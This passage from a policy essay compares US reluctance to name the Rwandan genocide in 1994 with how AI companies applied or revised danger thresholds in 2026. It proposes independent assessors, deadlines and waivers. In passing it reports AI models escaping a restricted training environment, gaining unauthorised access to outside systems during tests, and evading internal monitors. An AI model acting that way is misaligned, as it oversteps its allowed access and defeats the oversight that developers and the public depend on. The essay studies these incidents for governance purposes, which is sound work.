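The Astra case is better evidence, because the label delayed OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 18 August it had also stopped a late stage of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on 28 August and formally designated Astra Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

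OpenAI published its first finding within a day. In 1994 the State Department took 20 days to go from Christopher authorising "acts of genocide" to him saying "genocide" publicly. According to Forlini, the August pause was OpenAI's first over safety, and the company's safety framework had committed it to pausing at this threshold. OpenAI therefore applied the label despite its written duty to stop.

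The label was not the only cause, however. OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training because of the July break-in, which did not involve Astra. A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to another research model, which got out of a restricted training environment. That pause did not require anyone to declare that a threshold had been crossed. OpenAI was responding to an event it could observe and had a strong reason to stop until it understood what had gone wrong.

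Outsiders disagreed about how much they could conclude from the August pause. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote on X that it was a positive sign and could guide later decisions. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety group Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and would have lost more researchers without a pause. But he said the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check internally that a model behaves as intended. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July incident, which made it hard to tell whether the new safeguards were adequate.

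OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger was low enough. In its safety overview, it acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released the model anyway, on the grounds that Astra respected limits better in ordinary use and that the company had added other safeguards. The decision may have been reasonable, but competition is most likely to distort decisions of this kind.

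Anthropic did not pause. According to Axios, it said on 14 August that it would not need to if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for two models released on 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent incidents. Two companies with similar problems in the same month therefore reached opposite conclusions about whether to pause, and each could cite its own rules in support.

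### Two models released in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues compare two models released sixteen days apart, one from a company with a formal threshold for cyberattacks and the other from a company without one. Evaluators had tested AI agents on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. With a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. None of the earlier models in the comparison had ever completed it.

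OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and opened a programme that gave vetted users wider access. Mythos Preview met no formal threshold because Anthropic had none for cyberattacks. Anthropic had outlined such a category in an earlier version of its framework, but acknowledged that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in February 2026, two months before releasing Mythos Preview, without settling either.

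The evidence supports the claim that Mythos Preview was about as capable as GPT-5.5, which is all Anterola and colleagues need to show. They also judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High. The scores do not show that it was three times as capable, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least this wide in about one of every six comparisons of this size. Both models completed 22 steps on average, and Mythos Preview finished only 3 of 10 runs in an earlier evaluation.

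Anthropic still restricted a dangerous ability, although no label required it to. It gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), cyber defenders and infrastructure providers received the successor, Mythos 5, in June, while the public got the same model under the name Fable 5, with safeguards that passed risky questions to a weaker model.

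This is the reverse of Rwanda, where officials avoided both the word and the action. Anthropic had not committed to a cyber threshold, so outsiders could not have predicted from its framework what it would do, and nobody could have accused it of breaking a threshold if it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone. California's SB 53 penalises a developer for violating its framework, so a company that leaves a category out of its framework also removes one way to hold it to account.

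OpenAI's February decision complicates the comparison. The company had already classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High, even though the model completed none of its 10 runs on the same test. Anterola and colleagues propose that all companies add safeguards once a model first completes the attack. That rule alone would have triggered safeguards later than OpenAI's judgement did.

### Disputes over wording and tests

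#### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards in models rated High for cyberattack risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had given the model that rating but did not appear to have put the safeguards in place.

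OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that the model's less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

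OpenAI treated two uncertainties about GPT-5.3-Codex in opposite ways. In its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High for cyberattacks and was applying the label as a precaution. It also could not definitively measure the model's long-range autonomy, but it did not take precautions there. Doing so would have brought further duties, so this is what one would expect of a company avoiding them. However, OpenAI's experts may still have had good grounds for thinking that the model lacked autonomy.

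In May OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. It described its older framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Keeping the two documents separate could make it easier to argue that breaking a promise in the older one does not break the law. OpenAI did not give that as a reason, and a company subject to two new laws has an ordinary reason to publish such a document.

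#### Anthropic's biology threshold

Anthropic's higher biology threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In April 2026, while assessing Claude Opus 4.7, the company acknowledged that "many models already" gave significant help if the phrase was read literally. It argued that this reading did not match the risks it was worried about, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording.

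Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) quotes Anthropic as admitting that this judgement was "much less clear" than for any earlier model, and that the version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) confirms that the company had changed the threshold by August. The new wording is about replacing a leading specialist, which is a harder test to meet than giving significant help.

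In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the new threshold, and in November it judged the same of Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

The argument for the revision is sound. If most groups cannot design a new weapon because they lack rare expertise, a threshold should measure whether AI can replace that expertise. A threshold that many existing models cross, on a literal reading, does not help identify the dangerous ones. But Anthropic made the change after its models had begun to meet the old wording, and the new wording put them back below the threshold.

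Anthropic did not relax its safeguards at the same time. It says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one model released in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use the protected version, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for the other. The judgement therefore mattered more for the vetted organisations that work with fewer restrictions than for ordinary users.

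Google DeepMind has been slower to apply a similar label. In November 2025 it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its biology threshold, six months after Anthropic labelled Claude Opus 4. The two companies describe similar attackers, but Google DeepMind also asks whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale". Answering that requires estimating real-world effects as well as measuring the model, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree.

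#### Automated research

Anthropic revised its automated research threshold in July 2026, the same month METR suspected that Anthropic's models had already crossed it. On 1 September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was still well below the ability of its human researchers and was speeding up the company's AI research in line with current trends. It noted that METR's tests of the model were consistent with this. Anthropic made its announcement to investors in November.

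METR (2026) examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September. It found a substantial improvement on tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The finding does not contradict what Anthropic told investors, because a company can double its pace of progress without replacing its researchers. Mowshowitz used the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for his less charitable discussion of how the November system card treated this threat.

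Anthropic dropped its broader promise to pause in February, nine months before it declared the threshold met. One would expect this order if a label is easier to apply when it carries a lighter duty, much as Powell's disclaimer made the word "genocide" easier to use over Darfur. But Anthropic's models were also improving quickly, and that alone may explain the date.

#### Rewriting the frameworks

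OpenAI also began to revise its framework as its models reached the limits. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when its highest thresholds were hypothetical. Some revision was sensible, and the changes OpenAI announced in August added requirements. They extended monitoring to all late-stage training and testing that involved tools for its more capable models, and required more evidence of good behaviour before larger training runs.

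Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They note that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is learning or lowering its standards. Anthropic's August report lists and explains changes to its framework, so readers can judge the reasons, though the company still decides on the changes alone.

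A company could also keep a model below a threshold by testing it with a small token budget, even if the model would cross that threshold with a larger one. On the simulated network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues do not accuse any company of testing this way, but they would fix the budget in advance to prevent it.

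#### Gaps in the law

Legislators have also left gaps. California's category for loss of control does not cover an AI agent breaking into another company's computers during a test if nobody is hurt. The rule on deceptive models could apply only if the agent had also deceived its developer.

Gomez and colleagues offer an explanation other than evasion. People who write thresholds tend to use the kinds of harm that the law already defines, and they cannot write a workable threshold for something nobody has the data to detect. New kinds of incident therefore fall outside the rules by default.

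Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's exemption for research means the Act does not cover agents that escape from tests, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The Act excludes research and testing on a model before the developer puts it on the market, but it does not exclude tests in real-world conditions. An agent that has entered another company's systems is no longer confined to a laboratory, although the developer never meant to run a real-world test. If the lawyers are right, a company could have a serious accident with an unreleased model and not have to report it to the European Commission under the Act.

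### Avoidance or honest uncertainty

A company that avoids a label may issue the same statement as one that honestly doubts whether the label applies, but the rest of the record should differ between them.

| Evidence | A company avoiding the label | A company that is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal discussion | Staff discuss what the label would cost | Staff discuss what the tests show |
| Private and public language | Experts use the label internally while spokespeople do not | The same doubts appear in both |
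| Borderline cases | It applies cheap labels on weak evidence and demands more for costly ones | It uses one standard of evidence |
| Tests | It puts off tests that could settle the question | It looks for better tests |
| New wording | It raises the threshold once a model has met it | It explains the fault before a case depends on it |

The Rwandan record is unusually good on the first two points because it includes the State Department memo of 28 April 1994 and the secret intelligence reports. Researchers obtained these papers only years later. Nobody has published comparable internal papers on the AI decisions, so the case for deliberate avoidance will look weaker for AI, regardless of what the companies' managers discussed.

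OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex shows some sign of avoidance on the third point, since the company was cautious about the label but not about the further duty. With Astra, it applied a burdensome label before it was certain and told the public at once. One company can evidently act in both ways within six months. The Astra decision came weeks after a serious incident, when saying nothing had become riskier for OpenAI too.

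The biology case is mixed evidence. Anthropic explained the problem with its wording before changing it, but only once a case depended on that wording. However, it also published its doubts, and it blocked most biology queries even though it had concluded that the threshold was not met. A company that only wanted to avoid a burden would have had little reason to accept so much of it.

Honest uncertainty is also more plausible about biological threats than about cyberattacks. Evaluators can let a model attack a test network and count the steps it completes, but they cannot let anyone build and release a new pathogen. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues that biological ability is harder to observe, measure and understand than cyber ability, and that experts had better defined the dangerous level for cyberattacks.

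The public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic avoided the category of automated research. Anthropic made its announcement four months after METR's suspicion. It could have been reluctant to announce earlier, or its models could have crossed the threshold during those months. Anthropic's dated internal estimates of its pace of progress would show which.

### What carries over from Rwanda

According to Axios, AI companies have settled on "pacing" as a milder word for slowing down. Like "acts of genocide" in 1994, the word lets people acknowledge a problem without committing themselves to the obvious response. However, OpenAI also used the word "pause", and it did pause.

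Institutions still apply a label more readily once it requires less of them. OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical two days before releasing it, when the company already had the safeguards it thought necessary. American governments have likewise tended to announce findings of genocide when little new action would follow. Astra differs because the provisional label had already taken several weeks of work from OpenAI.

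That provisional label also had consequences, unlike "acts of genocide", which committed officials to nothing. When OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" a Critical model, it imposed stricter security and stopped some work, because it had decided to treat a possible danger much like a proven one.

AI companies can change the definitions of their own emergency categories. Christopher could choose his own words, but the definition of genocide was in a treaty that he could not rewrite in the middle of a crisis. Anthropic changed the definitions of two of its thresholds in 2026 while its models were close to them. An AI company could therefore do much of what US officials did in 1994 by editing a document instead of avoiding a word. An edit may attract less attention than a spokesperson struggling to answer a reporter, but anyone can compare the old and new versions.

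The evidence also differs. By late April 1994, hundreds of thousands of people in Rwanda were dead or in immediate danger, and the word "genocide" would have described killings that had already happened. Most AI thresholds describe what a model could do. If a company decides that a model has crossed one and takes precautions, and no disaster follows, it is hard to tell whether the company prevented a catastrophe or raised a false alarm. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about such a label for much longer than they could about Rwanda.

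None of the labels applied so far has required a company to stop for long while its competitors continued. The Astra label came closest, but OpenAI was selling the model within four weeks. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself would be a harder test, because it calls for a halt to development. OpenAI began rewriting the framework that contains this threshold before announcing that any model had met it.

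## Rules that make a crisis harder to leave unnamed

A label is easiest to avoid when the people who decide whether to apply it also bear the burden that comes with it. OpenAI can rewrite the threshold that would require it to halt, and in 1994 Christopher chose the phrase that his own department would have to defend. Lawyers, campaigners and former officials have proposed several rules to weaken the link between applying a label and bearing its burden. Governments have tried most of them in part, with mixed results.

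### Giving the finding to someone else

A court or an expert panel has no troops to send or product to delay, so its members can judge the evidence without fearing that their finding will oblige them to act. British governments insist that courts should decide whether genocide has taken place, but have given them hardly any way to do it. *Genocide Determination Bill* (2026), a briefing by House of Lords member David Alton, explains that a 2001 law lets British courts try only British citizens and residents for genocide abroad. Prosecutors have never brought such a case, and a trial would come years after the killing.

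Alton's bill, which he first introduced in 2016, would let survivors or their representatives ask the High Court for a preliminary finding of genocide, or of a serious risk of it. If the court made such a finding, a minister would have to refer the matter to an international court or organisation. Humanists UK (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, reports that it passed its second reading in the House of Lords on 17 July 2026. David Hannay, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations in 1994, has backed the bill or an earlier version.

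The Lords voted for that earlier version in 2021, by 308 to 182, as an amendment to a trade bill. Under the much weaker version that Parliament finally adopted, a parliamentary committee may state that there are credible reports of genocide in a country negotiating a free trade agreement with Britain, and can then force a debate and a vote. Existing trade partners are exempt, and no committee is required to investigate. David Alton writes that none did during trade talks with India, although speakers in India had publicly called for the killing of Muslims.

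Who appoints the outsiders also matters. In 1968 Nigeria was fighting to stop its Biafra region from seceding, and Britain, which armed Nigeria, pressed it to admit foreign observers. Buchwald and Keith quote the British aim of taking "the sting out of Biafran claims of genocide". The observers were military officers with no legal training or guidance on the question. They repeatedly reported that the word was unjustified, and American officials cited them to defend their own policy.

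Even a sound warning from an outsider may achieve nothing if no one is required to act on it, as happened with Waly Bacre Ndiaye's 1993 report on Rwanda.

With AI, an outside body would also need a right to see the evidence. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which developers can see most dangers first and have the least incentive to report them, while the people who could assess the harm cannot see what caused it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, which would give such a body sources other than the company's managers.

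### Acting on a serious risk

The International Court of Justice has already ruled that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns of a serious risk, so governments can't excuse inaction by saying they are waiting for proof that genocide is happening. Governments can act on risk when they want to, as Obama did in 2014 when he authorized airstrikes in Iraq to prevent a potential genocide of the Yazidis.

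But a duty that starts with a serious risk depends on somebody assessing the risk. According to David Alton, it emerged in November 2025 that Britain had last carried out its standard conflict assessment for Sudan in 2019. That was four years before the present war and two years before the guidance for such assessments covered atrocities. Officials therefore need a second duty, to look for risks on a fixed schedule, because otherwise they can avoid the first by not looking.

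Such rules also produce more false alarms, which can be hard to classify, as Biafra shows. In 1968, while running for president, Richard Nixon spoke of fears among the Igbo, the region's main ethnic group, that surrender would mean genocide. Nigeria won in 1970 and no massacre followed, so the warning was wrong. But by then about a million people had reportedly starved or otherwise died in the war, so a government that dismissed the warning would have been wrong to think that the Igbo were safe.

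Serious risks of genocide are also much more common than genocides. Governments will not accept a demanding duty that applies several times a year, so this rule is realistic only if the first steps it requires are modest.

### Triggers that need no decision

The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza in humans. Gomez and colleagues point out that even one case is enough. The rule works because a laboratory test can confirm the disease and the government only has to send a notice.

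Intent to destroy a group can't be measured directly, so a trigger for mass killing would have to use something countable, such as 1,000 civilian deaths in a week. Rwanda would have passed that level within days, since the Red Cross was already speaking of tens of thousands of dead by 10 April. But the same threshold would cover some sieges and bombing campaigns, and a government that wanted to stay below it could keep out the people counting the dead. People will adjust figures when a category depends on them, as IndyMac's backdated payment showed.

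Buchwald and Keith oppose attaching automatic consequences to a finding of genocide. They argue that officials would then decide based on whether they wanted the consequences, rather than candidly assessing the facts, and that campaigners would lobby on the same basis. Buchwald repeated the warning in *Ending Genocide* (2021), his testimony to a US commission on religious freedom. The objection is strong when an official makes the finding but weaker when the finding depends on a numerical threshold, though the lobbying would then shift to whoever sets the threshold.

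Anterola and colleagues' method for estimating harm from AI shows how much judgement can be hidden in a number. They estimate the yearly harm from each type of cyberattack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that one succeeds and h the harm from a success. They subtract the harm expected without AI, add up the differences, and adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. Public access counts as 1, access for vetted users as less than 1, and freely downloadable weights possibly as more than 1.

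Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model raised that damage by 0.2 per cent, the extra harm would be $1 billion on the central estimate, but $200 million or $2 billion at the ends of the interval. Whether the model crossed a $1 billion trigger could therefore depend on a figure that nobody knows to within a factor of two. They call their inputs illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. For automated research, they ask whether a model breaks the previous trend in AI progress instead of using expected harm.

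### A deadline and published reasons

The State Department never decided whether Egypt had had a coup, because no law required it to. But in December 2015 Congress gave the secretary of state 90 days to report whether Islamic State's persecution of Christians and others amounted to mass atrocities or genocide. Kerry announced his finding on the day the deadline expired. Buchwald and Keith think the deadline helped to force a decision, if imperfectly.

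The same law also covered Myanmar, but the department's report to Congress on the Rohingya did not discuss genocide. A deadline works only if the department must also say whether genocide occurred.

Rwanda offers the best evidence that a short deadline is practical. Once the Geneva session gave State Department lawyers a deadline, Joan Donoghue drafted her analysis within three days of the US mission's request for guidance. Buchwald and Keith call the conclusion about Rwanda "self-evident" and say such cases don't need the long review that later became usual.

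Deadlines can also produce the answer that campaigners want. In February 2016 Kerry told Congress that he had asked for "some reevaluation" of the violence against Christians, which implied that his staff had not yet found it to be genocide. On 15 March the House of Representatives declared that it was, and two days later Kerry agreed. He may have been right, but he did not give the exact basis for his conclusion, and Buchwald and Keith can only list four possibilities. If he had published his reasons, outsiders could have judged whether the evidence or the pressure had changed his mind. But proof of intent often comes from secret intelligence, and officials would have to declassify some of it to publish their reasons.

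### Naming the crisis and declining to act

Buchwald and Keith recommend that the US government never withhold the word "genocide" just to avoid political pressure. If officials are unwilling to take stronger measures, they should say so and explain why. A formal waiver, like the one Congress created for coups, would turn this advice into a rule. An official could apply the label and then sign a public statement declining the action attached to it.

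A waiver improves on the strict duty only if officials don't sign it too often. In the earlier illustration, the strict duty led to action in 24 per cent of real crises, because officials often withheld the label. If the option of a waiver led them to use the label in 90 per cent of real crises, governments would need to act in about 27 per cent of those labelled crises to match the strict duty (0.24 ÷ 0.9). They could waive the duty in the rest, almost three-quarters of those cases.

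But waivers can easily become routine. Powell told the Senate in one sentence that his finding on Darfur required no new action, and any successor could copy that sentence. A waiver would be harder to issue without thinking if it expired after a month, listed each measure refused and needed the president's own signature. Clinton never convened his senior advisers over Rwanda, so a document that only he could sign would at least have brought the question to him.

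### Small first duties

In 2008, the Genocide Prevention Task Force, which Madeleine Albright co-chaired, proposed that an acute warning of genocide or mass atrocities should be an "automatic trigger" of a US policy review, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Preventing Genocide*. The review would be compulsory, but its outcome would be open. The Prevention and Protection Working Group (2020), a coalition of campaign groups, proposed that a finding of increased risk should first lead to a notification. Buchwald and Keith suggest a "playbook" of steps, from meeting victims to imposing sanctions and strengthening peacekeeping missions, which officials would have to consider in every grave case but would not have to take.

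In the model of one official's decision, a small duty leads the official to act sooner. With a burden of 80 units, the official waits 6.6 weeks before using the label. If the first step carries a burden of only 5 units, the required probability falls from 0.83 to 0.21, and the official takes that step after 2.3 weeks.

Darfur offers some evidence that one step toward naming a crisis can lead to another. US officials first charged "ethnic cleansing", which Buchwald and Keith call a "gateway term" because it was easier to prove than genocide. Sending interviewers to Chad then put the State Department under pressure to announce whether the crisis was genocide, whatever the interviewers found.

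In Rwanda the milder steps had the opposite effect. Officials stopped at the phrase "acts of genocide" and at the promise of a UN investigation. The outcomes differed partly because Powell wanted to reach a finding and Christopher did not. A rule cannot make an official want a finding, but it can give each step an end date, after which the next step begins unless a named official publicly cancels it.

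### A broader word

The last approach is to stop arguing over whether a crisis is genocide. In *Genocide and Atrocity Crimes*, Scheffer (2006) proposes that governments should be free to use "genocide" politically, including for its early signs, without first making a legal finding or implying that they must send troops. He also proposes a new term, "atrocity crimes", to cover genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.

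The 2008 task force took a similar view. The chapter in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defining the Challenge* uses "genocide and mass atrocities" for all large-scale, deliberate attacks on civilians, and does not specify which groups deserve protection. This broad definition was meant to avoid the legal arguments that had repeatedly delayed action. Under it, Donoghue could have skipped the question of intent to destroy a group, the only one of her three that she found difficult.

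In *Do the Right Thing*, Sewall calls the approach sensible, although it raises its own questions of definition, such as what counts as "large-scale." Some scholars set the minimum for a mass atrocity at 1,000 civilian deaths in a year, others at 5,000, and others set no minimum.

Governments do seem to apply a broader term more quickly. During the Kosovo war, American officials said that Serbian forces were clearly committing crimes against humanity, apparently after a much less formal process than a genocide determination involves. But victims and their supporters may not accept the broader term. In 2015 and 2016, Christian groups feared that the government would describe Islamic State's attacks on Christians as "merely" crimes against humanity, and campaigned for the word "genocide". Scheffer's looser political use of "genocide" carries a different risk, because a government that uses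 the word on thin evidence may persuade nobody, as Powell partly found over Darfur.

The broader term is therefore most useful for starting a response. Governments should not have to give up the word "genocide", which many survivors value as recognition of what happened to them.

### The rules applied to April 1994

Suppose that in 1994 the United States had combined an independent finding, a deadline and small initial duties. A panel with access to secret intelligence would decide whether there was a serious risk of genocide and whether genocide was taking place. Embassies, intelligence agencies, congressional committees and human rights groups could request a finding. The panel would have seven days to answer yes or no to each question, with public reasons, and would have to answer again every week while the killing continued.

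If the panel finds a serious risk, the president's senior advisers must meet within 48 hours and share the American evidence with the Security Council. If it finds genocide, the president has 48 hours to announce what the United States will do and what it refuses to do.

| Date | Who must say what | Where avoidance is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | The embassy in Kigali reports the killing of Tutsi and asks for a finding | Staff could call it political murder and ask for nothing |
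| 11 April | The Pentagon gives the panel its forecast of hundreds of thousands of deaths | Agencies could hold back their best evidence |
| 14 April | The panel says yes to serious risk and probably no to genocide | Members could take the killing for another Burundi |
| 16 April | Clinton's advisers tell the Security Council what they know | They could send deputies and share only a vague summary |
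| 21 April | The panel replies again, on the day of the vote to cut UNAMIR | It could honestly say no to genocide, as the CIA first used the word two days later |
| 28 April | The panel says yes to genocide | The State Department could dispute its reasons |
| 30 April | Clinton says what the country will and will not do | He could say that current policy is enough |

The answers in the table are judgements about what a competent panel would have concluded from the evidence available on each date. By 28 April, that evidence included the week's intelligence reports and Ambassador Rawson's statement about who was ordering the killing. A finding that day would have come 23 days before Christopher authorised the phrase "acts of genocide" and 43 days before he said "genocide" in public.

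The reply on 14 April matters more, because it would have come one day before Christopher's cable demanding that all the peacekeepers leave. Christopher could still have sent the cable, but Albright's deputy would have had to defend it at the Security Council after an American panel had publicly found a serious risk of genocide. Ibrahim Gambari could also have quoted the panel when he argued for a larger force.

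The length of the deadline is crucial. Congress allowed ninety days in the Islamic State case. In Rwanda, a ninety-day deadline starting on 7 April would have expired on 6 July, two days after the RPF captured Kigali.

### The same rules applied to an AI emergency

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model may have crossed the threshold for automated research. A law names an assessor that the developer neither chooses nor pays.

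| Day | Who must say what | Where avoidance is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The head of testing tells the assessor and a government office that the model has reached an agreed warning score | The company could test late, limit the model's token budget or call the result preliminary |
| 2 | The chief executive confirms in writing that the assessor has the model, the raw results and internal estimates of the pace of research | The company could withhold data as trade secrets |
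| 10 | The assessor says whether it can rule out a crossing; if not, the company tightens security and postpones any larger training run, and the government calls in other developers | The company could make progress through many smaller runs |
| 30 | The assessor says yes or no, with published reasons | It could say that it cannot tell, and the day-10 measures could become permanent |
| 35 | If the answer is yes, governments meet, and each says whether it will require a halt, other safeguards or nothing | Each could say that foreign competitors leave it no choice |

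Two details of this schedule address the disputes of 2026. From day 0, the company may not apply a new definition of the threshold to the model in question. A revision can wait for the next model, though Bommasani and colleagues are right that thresholds have to change as the technology does and that regulators may need to replace the measure itself. An assessor who cannot tell on day 30 must also answer again by day 50, and explain what evidence is missing and who has it.

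Avoidance is easiest at a different point in each example. In Rwanda, someone else could have asked for a finding if the embassy did not, but in the AI case the whole schedule depends on the company's message on day 0. Fixed test dates, a fixed token budget and protection for employees who report a missed warning would therefore help more than a shorter deadline for the assessor.

A false alarm under this schedule would mean about a month of stricter security and a postponed training run for the developer, about as long as the delay OpenAI accepted over Astra. It would still be unfair if only one company had to do this while its rivals carried on, and that would give the head of testing a reason to hesitate. Anterola and colleagues would reduce the problem by giving every company the same minimum threshold and way of measuring it. Outsiders could use such a standard to compare companies now,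 but enforcing it would take an oversight body that could audit and penalize developers.
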